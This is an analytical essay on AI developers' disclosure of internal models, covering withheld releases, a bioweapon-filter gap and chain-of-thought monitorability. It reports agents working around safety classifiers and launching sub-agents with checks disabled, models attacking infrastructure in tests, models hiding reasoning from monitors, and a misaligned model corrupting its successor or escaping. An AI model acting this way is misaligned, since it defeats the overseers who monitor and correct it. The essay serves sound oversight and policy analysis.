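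Verification is also weaker than economic models of disclosure assume. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly confirm a report on an internal model without access to the model and the systems around it. Some outsiders now have access. In 2026, METR published a risk assessment after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models. Such verification moves the industry closer to Milgrom's assumptions, but only for the models and facts that METR could see.

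Finally, companies disclose more bad news than the basic models predict. OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, and Anthropic replaced its own mild account of the July incidents with a harsher one. Among the reasons Smith gives for such disclosures by ordinary companies, managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if they reveal a problem too late. Both reasons matter more to a company that expects to need outsiders' trust for years than to one concerned only with its valuation this month.

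### What a company could gain by speaking

The most obvious benefit of disclosure is trust. Charnock and colleagues argue that a public record lets outsiders compare a company's later behaviour with what it said, so a company that creates one has more to lose by misleading people. The record also reassures the company's own board and safety staff. Outsiders may also find faults. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company could then fix. He needed Anthropic to give him access, so a public summary alone wouldn't have had the same effect.

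Warning the public about a riskier mode can help people defend themselves. AI Frontiers suggests that the time between a capability appearing inside a company and its public release could serve as an "adaptation buffer". Security companies could use the stronger model to repair weaknesses before attackers get something similar. Project Glasswing closely fits this idea. Anthropic could have offered the model to its partners under a confidentiality agreement, but the public announcement also reached the many software maintainers who weren't partners.

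Companies can also shape the rules they will have to follow. Charnock and colleagues think a developer may disclose good practice so that others see it as the best in the industry, and that this puts pressure on competitors. But they also see a risk that a company could point to a rival's weaker practice as proof that its own is good enough.

The risk of a leak is another reason to announce a riskier mode early. After the draft about Mythos became public, Anthropic had to confirm the model's existence before it was ready to explain the safeguards and the terms of access. Presumably, a company that expects a leak loses less by announcing a mode than one that is confident it can keep the secret. The xAI leak and the intrusion at OpenAI suggest that no developer should be very confident of that.

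The last benefit, publicity, is the most contentious. To warn that a model is dangerous, a company has to claim that it is powerful.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news. OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared misuse. People soon summed up the decision as "too dangerous to release". Some AI researchers considered it a wise precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

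OpenAI revised its position in May and began what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of the model. In June, its policy director, Jack Clark, described this to the US Congress as a prototype for responsible norms. OpenAI released the full model in November, after the harms it had feared did not appear. According to The Decoder, this was probably partly because alternatives were available by then.

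That explanation makes GPT-2 difficult to use as evidence for either side. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have achieved little because others could build the same thing. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, made the second argument in 2019. She didn't think the staged release was particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

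OpenAI told the public that the larger GPT-2 model existed, so this isn't a case of a company hiding a riskier mode. But outsiders couldn't test the full version and had to judge OpenAI's warning about it largely by how much they trusted the company.

Withholding models didn't become the norm. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a programming interface, and Meta released its LLaMA models openly. Developers generally used refusal training and pre-launch tests to try to make a model safe enough to release. Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. The company helped establish those practices, but in 2026 it went back to withholding a model.

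### Was Mythos caution or marketing?

The argument that Anthropic's caution was marketing resembles the one made about GPT-2. By declaring Mythos Preview too risky for general release, Anthropic told investors and future customers that it had an exceptionally strong product. It chose large companies as partners and said they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. The leaked drafts show that the announcement Anthropic had been preparing included cybersecurity risk. Dean Ball's later objection to Fable 5's hidden limits reflected a similar suspicion.

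Anthropic's best reply is its evidence, which was much more concrete than OpenAI's in 2019. According to The Decoder, the company reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had reached five million times without detecting it. It found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a working exploit without human help.

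This software's maintainers can check whether such flaws exist, but nobody could confirm in advance OpenAI's 2019 predictions about how people would misuse a text generator.

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6. In a test on flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of the program's execution in ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 did so in one. These are Anthropic's own figures, but AISI's later tests of Mythos 5 also point to serious cyber skill.

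The Decoder also cites outside security experts. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong or low quality, and then suddenly changed. Thomas Ptacek argued in late March that coding agents would transform the search for vulnerabilities. Both views support Anthropic's claim that AI had become much better at this work. They offer less support for withholding Mythos in particular, because they describe a general trend. If other models were already good at finding flaws, withholding one model would protect people less.

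It's hard to infer Anthropic's motive from the money involved. It promised up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The donations were a real expense, but the credits were for Anthropic's own model, so they cost it less than their face value and may also have won it customers. Anthropic also gave up income from a general release, but only for a few months.

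Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June broadly followed a plan it had announced in April, though sceptics could see the release as proof that the danger had been exaggerated. Anthropic had said it would release models of this class once it had developed the necessary safeguards, and Fable 5's classifiers kept most of the model's offensive skill from the public. OpenAI, by contrast, eventually published the full GPT-2. Anthropic did depart from one detail of its plan, which was to refine the safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

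All this makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger. It doesn't show that caution was the company's only motive, because a company that wanted both safety and attention could have done the same. The public benefits from a warning about a real danger even if the company also gets publicity from it. But the prospect of publicity gives a company a reason to announce that its model can break into operating systems, and little reason to report that its monitors missed an agent or that it never tested a high-computation mode.

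## What do disclosure and silence tell outsiders about safety?

When outsiders learn that a company has a riskier mode, they have reason to check which configuration its earlier safety claims described. In August 2026, Anthropic had to do this with one of its own claims. Its Risk Reports assess the danger from all its models together. In the first report, in February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make chemical or biological weapons as very low.

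That report had overlooked the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biological classifiers were off there for eleven months, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both logging and blocking.

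Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did no harm, but it changed its February rating to low and now considers it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere.

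The original rating may have been right for the public product. A safety claim holds for the configuration the developer tested. Whether it also holds for a different configuration depends on what made the tested one safe.

### Removable safeguards and lasting dispositions

If a model is safe because classifiers block its dangerous answers, outsiders need to know who can run it without them. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the classifiers and can remove the refusals with further training. The main protection left is the limits of the model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that these limits are especially hard to assess for the most advanced unreleased models. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should secure their internal models first, because these include models without guardrails and others trained to be as dangerous as possible.

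Insiders can misuse a model without stealing it. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The Next Web reports that they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public, so restricted access was supposed to be the main safeguard. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights.

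A model may also be safe because of its dispositions, for example if it doesn't try to deceive people or get around limits. But dispositions can change with the mode. A helpful-only variant has different weights, and an agent with broad permissions has opportunities to misbehave that a chatbot doesn't. In tests, OpenAI's models attacked infrastructure far less often when they ran with a public product's prompt and software.

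Anthropic's August Risk Report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across many situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely and expects little harm from the context-dependent kind, though with less confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the argument about context-dependent misalignment weak because it relies mostly on Anthropic's experience. He adds that the relevant context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. A riskier mode also changes the context, so good results from the public version are limited evidence that the riskier mode is safe.

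Developers may also know less about the other mode. Stix and colleagues warn that without systematic tests before internal use, staff may discover a system's capabilities only by working with it, after the company has chosen the safeguards. The August report revealed an unreleased model called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff use it heavily, although it hasn't gone through all the tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

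### One eleventh of the failures

Take the invented company with four configurations again. A is its public default, and D is the helpful-only variant that its own staff use with broad tool access. Suppose that in one month A does 1,000,000 tasks and D does 20,000, with these rates of serious failure:

| Configuration | Tasks | Failure rate | Expected failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
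| A | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 9% |
| D | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 91% |
| Both | 1,020,000 | About 1 in 93,000 | 11 | 100% |

A safety report on A alone could be accurate and still cover only one eleventh of the expected failures. D does about 2% of the work, so it would be easy to dismiss as a minor internal tool.

A short test of D might not reveal the problem either. Testers who gave it 500 tasks would have a 78% chance of seeing no failures. They would need about 6,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 2,000.

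The table doesn't show how much harm follows from each failure. If the company's monitors stop nine of D's ten failures before they do damage, only one gets through, the same number as for A. But a failure by an agent with access to the company's infrastructure could be far worse than one in a chat.

Anthropic's September card reports that internal monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting sub-agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could mean almost 1,000 cases in ten million completions but fewer than ten in 100,000, so readers also need to know the volume of use to estimate the number of cases. The rate covers only cases that the monitoring detected, and not all of them were necessarily serious.

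### Why the developer that discloses may not be the worse one

Anthropic has disclosed safeguard failures on its contractor platforms, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking developers by the bad news they publish would put Anthropic near the bottom, but a rival's silence could mean either that it has no such gap or that it never looked for one. Anthropic itself missed the gap for eleven months, and says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same thing.

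How much a disclosure should change someone's opinion depends on what they expected. Zvi Mowshowitz had assumed that Anthropic had made mistakes at least this bad, and he hadn't expected it to reveal them all. The report therefore made him somewhat more positive about the company, provided it hadn't left out the worst mistakes. Someone who had believed the February rating should become more worried about Anthropic, and probably about its competitors too, since they could make a similar error with an internal setting.

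Mowshowitz's proviso matters because Anthropic left things out. It asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of its assessment with internal records, and published the model's review. The review described the assessment as candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer, but Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair.

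Outsiders can compare two companies' safety more reliably when someone has run the same test on both companies' models, or when both companies have searched equally hard for failures and published by the same rules. Otherwise, a long list of disclosed failures may reflect a careful search as much as poor safety.

### When silence becomes a warning

Suppose 30% of developers have a serious undisclosed problem in a riskier mode. Of these, 90% publish nothing about such modes, and the rest publish something but leave out the problem. Of the developers with no such problem, 60% are silent too, perhaps because publishing is expensive or would help rivals. The probability that a silent developer has a serious problem is then

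(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

An outsider who started at 30% has learned very little. Now suppose that disclosure becomes customary, and only 10% of the developers without a problem stay silent:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

| Developers without a problem who stay silent | Silent developers, as a share of all | Chance that a silent developer has a problem |
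|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 39% |
| 30% | 48% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 79% |

The developers with problems behave the same way in every row, so silence becomes a stronger warning only because fewer developers have a harmless reason for it. In practice, a norm would probably also lead some developers with problems to publish something. If only 50% of them stayed silent, the last figure would be 68%. All these inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real share of developers with serious problems.

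A company's silence tells outsiders little about safety unless disclosure is customary. Developers usually publish a system card for released models, which is why critics noticed the missing safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro. There is no comparable custom for internal models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and 20% expected public release. One thought companies would sell cheaper models distilled from a stronger one that they never released.

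Regulators have the same difficulty. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators lack the information they need to oversee internal systems because they can't independently find out which ones exist. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is an extreme case. It has never released a model, and according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, the US government has no visibility into it. Outsiders can't tell from this whether its models are dangerous or whether it has any strong models at all.

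### Does keeping a model internal make it safe?

On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

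Two dozen sources are many for a news story, but they are a small and perhaps unusually worried part of the two workforces. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* points out that Axios doesn't name the employees or include any executive's response to their fear that leaders will put profits before safety. Axios also attributes the Hugging Face attack to unreleased models, although one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The claim about capability has better support. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude.

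An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the idea of keeping models internal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

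Anthropic's statement is right about several risks. Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing or jailbreaking it, but thieves and insiders can still gain access to it, and it can still do damage in its daily work. Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models by that work, which they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure.

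Anthropic gives Model 2 some of these tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use the model for coding, agentic work and data generation. If it has an unnoticed flaw, the data it generates could pass that flaw on to models the public uses. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that a compromised internal system could corrupt its successors in this way, with subtle biases that compound over time. There is no public evidence that Model 2 has done so, but Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its capability assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

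Public use also exposes problems that a company's own staff might miss or tolerate. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one compromise under discussion is to release a model only through limited applications for business, science or mathematics. This would keep the full model away from most attackers, but it would not make the company's own use any safer.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

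The America First Policy Institute, a think tank supportive of the Trump administration, estimates that undisclosed models had a lead of about two months as of early 2026, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure. Its one example is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. That delay is twice the estimate, and o3's existence was public throughout.

Buck gives a similar figure in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research. His median guess is that inside information would be worth as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His figure covers everything an employee learns that helps with safety, including training methods and how colleagues react to bad news, and he is a well-connected outsider, so it doesn't confirm the two-month estimate. He doesn't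 think employees now learn about new capabilities much sooner than other people do.

The better-documented cases measure several different gaps:

| Model | What the gap measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of its initial training to release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known existence inside OpenAI to release | About 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement to release | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal availability to announcement | At least 6 weeks |
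| Models of the Mythos class | First internal use to the release of Fable 5 | 15 weeks |
| Model 2 | Lead over Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index | About 1 month of progress |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the six-week figure for Mythos Preview. The 15 weeks run from February 24, when Anthropic began using Mythos internally, to June 9. For Model 2, Zvi Mowshowitz converts a lead of 1.5 index points into about a month, but he suspects this is too low. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A model designed for internal research could be well ahead on such a test and only slightly ahead on a general index.

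Two months is a plausible round number for early 2026, but it isn't a measurement, and it may not hold at the end of the year. The people who spoke to Axios in November said the internal models were far ahead but gave no figure. Buck expected competition to narrow the gap at first, since a company that delays a release can lose customers. He thought the gap could widen again if one company's models sped up its research so much that the company no longer felt pressure to release them.

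### The argument for a smaller gap

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. Its author is mainly worried about an AI seizing power for its own goals or for a small group of people.

The argument starts with a company that uses one model to automate the research that produces the next. If the first model is misaligned, it can influence the goals of its successor. By the time the company is deciding whether to release a successor powerful enough to take over, that successor already has harmful goals. Checks before release may then fail, because the system could pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. On this argument, safety efforts should begin before the company hands its research over to a model.

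A wide gap between a company's internal and released models would leave outsiders with an outdated idea of what AI can do and limit the best tools to a few people. Outside safety researchers would also have weaker models to study and work with. The author thinks that giving access only to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of these benefits. Ideally, a company would release a model before using it to automate AI research.

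The best argument for delaying a model's release is the risk of misuse. A public model can help someone plan a biological attack before anyone has built defences, and a delay lets defenders use the stronger model first. The author accepts that delay probably reduces this danger in the short term, but is unsure about the next few years and suspects that it makes things worse in the long run, partly because society would be unprepared for a large jump in the capability of public models.

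Release also helps rival developers, who can use the model for their own research or train on its answers. The author thinks this may be the biggest downside of public release, and suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. Delaying a release could also be a first step towards slowing internal use, but the author wants people who support a delay for that reason to say so openly.

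Whether misalignment or public misuse is the more immediate concern depends on how close companies are to handing their research over to models. In August, Anthropic said that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If people still direct and check most of the work, a misaligned model has fewer chances to shape its successor, and misuse is the more immediate concern. Misalignment becomes more of a concern relative to misuse as models do more research with less supervision.

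Model 2 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company's decision not to release a model. Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily and doesn't plan to release it, the combination the essay warns against. But Zvi Mowshowitz sees several plausible good reasons for this. The model may be too specialised for customers or too dangerous, or its release might speed up other developers. Anthropic told Axios only that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them.

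## Should companies disclose designs whose reasoning is harder to read?

OpenAI and METR reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face partly from the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. According to Peter Wildeford, of the think tank AI Policy Network, this was one of the only ways to piece the attack together (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). A company can lose such evidence without removing any safeguard if it changes the model's design so that the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

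### Why models write down their reasoning

A language model processes text in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Leading models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Each pass through the layers produces one token. If a problem needs more steps than a single pass allows, the model writes out an intermediate result and uses it as input for another pass. Researchers call this written reasoning the chain of thought.

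Developers introduced chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, to make models more capable, but it also helps people oversee them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that monitors have used it to catch models cheating on tasks and scheming. Monitoring works best for harms that take complex reasoning, because the model has to write some of that reasoning down. A harmful act that needs little thought may leave no trace in the written reasoning, and more advanced models may learn to hide their intentions.

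A model loses information when it reasons in text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, roughly as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives this loss as one reason developers might let models reason in their internal states instead. Such reasoning, which humans can't read, is informally called "neuralese."

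In a latent reasoning design, the model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing a token. A looped transformer does this on a smaller scale, running the state through some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Agents could also pass internal states to one another instead of messages. They would not have to compress everything into words, but overseers would have no conversation to read.

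These designs have drawbacks for developers too. Ordinary models can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while a model that feeds its state forward has to process them in order. Developers also have no large collection of human thoughts in numerical form to train it on. And they read the chain of thought to find out why a model ignored an instruction, which is harder to do with these designs.

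### How much can a model do without writing?

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure called *opaque serial depth*, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. "Serial" means each operation needs the result of an earlier one, so operations that run side by side don't add to the length.

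Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, define more exactly what counts as readable. Roughly, the model must produce text at that point, using tokens whose meanings it first learned from material that humans can understand. For a standard model, Redwood Research gives this approximation, with both logarithms rounded up:

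depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context + 17)

Width is how many numbers make up the internal state for one token, and context is the length of the text in tokens. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations, so the depth is 8,600.

| How the invented model works | Layers in a row with nothing readable | Opaque serial depth |
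|---|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, one per pass | 100 | 8,600 |
| Does the same, but goes through all its layers twice per token | 200 | 17,200 |
| Ten copies work in a chain, each passing its internal state to the next after one pass | 1,000 | 86,000 |
| Feeds its internal state back for 1,000 passes before writing | 100,000 | 8,600,000 |

The first and last rows both involve 1,000 passes through 100 layers, but an overseer can read something after every pass in the first row and only at the end in the last.

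Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. The looped model in the table is therefore barely outside the current range, while the last design has about 500 times the depth of the highest open model. Depth in open models has grown slowly for years, so a jump of that size would be obvious to anyone who saw the figure. Developers can also calculate a design's depth before training, when they would lose little by abandoning it.

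The measure covers only how much hidden reasoning a model could do. Running the same layers again doesn't give a model new knowledge, so a looped model with twice the depth may be only slightly more capable.

### An industry preference with exceptions

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, recommended that developers prefer designs in which a model must write out its reasoning to work through long chains of steps. It said developers should keep this preference until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal states as from its written reasoning. The Forum also wants developers to create and publish tests of monitorability, report the results in model cards and let the scores influence decisions about data, algorithms and architecture.

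Another norm is not to train the chain of thought to "look nice". If a developer rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write harmless reasoning and then do something else. The Forum declines to recommend publishing internal reasoning for a related reason. A company that expected the public to read its model's reasoning would be under pressure to clean it up, and overseers would then read the cleaned version.

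Both the preference for readable designs and the norm about training apply only "all else equal", and the Forum accepts that other considerations may override them. It doesn't say how large a gain in capability or efficiency would override them.

### What OpenAI has published about Astra

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's measure, said that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

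Two days later, OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra tends to write shorter reasoning, which often omits what a monitor would need. The gap in monitorability between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol narrows when Astra writes more. Monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, though those that saw only actions did better.

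Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI measured this ability by switching the reasoning off, and disclosed the results even though it says it has no current plans to offer that setting to customers.

Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave its models harmless instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model without such control would struggle to hide much, though having it doesn't prove that a model hides anything.

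OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring, and that the company saw no sign of the model hiding reasoning in unrelated text. OpenAI released Astra because it respected security and safety limits better than Sol in other tests. But the less a model writes, the harder it is to tell why it behaved well in a test. OpenAI says it won't accept further degradation beyond a limit without new evidence that its models stay aligned in new situations. The card gives no figure for that limit, so outsiders can't tell when a model has reached it.

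The role of Astra's architecture is disputed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the change in control didn't come from architecture, but it also found that this control increased along with the ability to work without writing. Redwood Research thinks the cause of the lower monitorability is unclear and the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the company's ability to rely on written reasoning "progressively diminishing", partly because models have become better at manipulating what they write.

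In response to The Information, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to Astral Codex Ten, Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra's depth is close to the ordinary range, and that much looping is no worse for overseers than a somewhat deeper model. But OpenAI never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't use this ratio to calculate Astra's depth.

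The ratio also doesn't show how many loops OpenAI trained the model to use. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the possibility that Astra learned to use many loops and that OpenAI restricts it to a few for now. If so, OpenAI could easily raise the number under competitive pressure, whereas a deeper ordinary model has no such setting.

OpenAI has come close to acknowledging limited looping in Astra. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), an audit of developers' disclosures, found that the company had not categorically confirmed the design as of November. The audit also found no confirmed case of a frontier model that uses latent reasoning. Pachocki has promised more details of Astra's architecture.

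### What Redwood Research wants companies to report

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 10, 2026) would cover any general-purpose model inside a company if it is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It includes prototypes the company never plans to release, because a risky design is likely to appear in them first. It would probably have covered Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

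Each company would report the rough spread of opaque serial depth across these models, including the depth of the deepest one in more than trivial use. It could express these figures as multiples of an open model's depth. Ideally, it would also describe how its agents communicate, such as whether they exchange internal states or store shared memories in that form. Instead of depth, or alongside it, a company could report whether a new method improves what its models can do without writing out their reasoning much faster than it improves their overall ability.

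A third party would verify the depth figures without having to see the architecture. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false figures to the verifier.

Companies would also publish what they know about how monitorable these models are and how that varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and report to the public, leaving out trade secrets. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design makes a model significantly deeper.

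Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which designs it thinks could reduce monitorability, what evidence would show that such a design is harmless, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants to know roughly how much of a company's research goes into such designs. This policy would make commitments like OpenAI's unspecified limit concrete.

### Four indicators and an audit

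Redwood's proposal is mainly about what a design makes possible. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026, is more about how well monitoring works in practice. They proposed four indicators, along with access to the raw reasoning for outside evaluators. After the reports about Astra, Davies and Bearman added that the evaluators should also get details of the architecture, because a model can write plenty of reasoning and still do much of its thinking outside that text.

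| Disclosure | What the company would provide | Audit result for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Tests of whether the written reasoning matches the computation behind the answer | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | Partial |
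| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions | Full |
| Outside access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details for qualified evaluators | Partial |

Testers need several tests for faithfulness because written reasoning can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then invent reasons for it, or it may hide information in its choice of words. To look for hidden information, a tester can reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model does worse. If it does, the model was relying partly on the exact wording.

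The audit covers publications up to mid-October 2026. Davies and Bearman conclude that no developer provides the full set, but that doing so is feasible because each item has been reported by at least one developer. Their table supports the claim of feasibility only weakly, since they found full disclosure only for uplift, and even there the companies use different tasks and metrics. The same mark can also cover different levels of disclosure. For example, Google DeepMind reports readability in nearly the proposed form, but doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports.

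Astra is one of several such models. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos-class models. Without a common test, nobody can say which of the three companies' models have lost the most legibility.

### Trade secrets, copying and an imperfect measure

Companies have good reason to protect their architectures. Davies and Bearman rate disclosure of architecture 2 out of 5 for strategic realism, compared with 4 for outside access to raw reasoning. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architectural details with evaluators when those details are highly relevant to a risk, but warns of accidental leaks. Raw reasoning is sensitive too, since rivals can train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

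Redwood admits that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property but thinks the public interest outweighs this. Publishing a depth figure reveals far less than publishing the design, but rivals could still infer from a hundredfold increase that someone had made latent reasoning work at scale. A reasonable compromise is to publish depth and test results and show the design and raw reasoning only to vetted evaluators. This also takes account of the Forum's worry about public pressure.

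Disclosing a design might lead rivals to copy it, but secrecy offers little protection against that. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less afraid of Astra itself than of other companies adopting its technique and taking it further. Yet Raschka points out that the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B already uses its 22 layers twice, and the press reported Astra's design before the model was released. Companies also have reasons of their own to adopt such designs, since looping saves money and hidden reasoning is harder for a competitor to train on. Regular reports would at least let a company that avoids these designs see whether its competitors are avoiding them too. Davies and Bearman count this among the main benefits of reporting.

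The objection that depth is an incomplete measure is correct. Further training can make a model's written reasoning unreadable without changing the model's depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, gets a high depth figure because of long chains of tiny calculations, which Redwood considers a flaw in its own definition. The measure also doesn't detect when models that already loop deeply switch from exchanging text to exchanging internal states. If OpenAI is right about the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning, measuring depth would not have warned of that change either. Redwood therefore wants companies to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

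Direct tests have a different weakness, because a company can train its models to score well on them. Davies and Bearman try to prevent this by specifying what companies should report but not which tests to use. That makes the tests harder to game, but it also lets companies keep using different methods, which made the audit by Davies and Bearman so difficult to interpret.

Disclosure alone doesn't preserve readable reasoning. OpenAI published Astra's poor results, faced questions from a US senator and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. They cite a stricter proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who want developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability, and who would consider regulation to preserve transparent designs.

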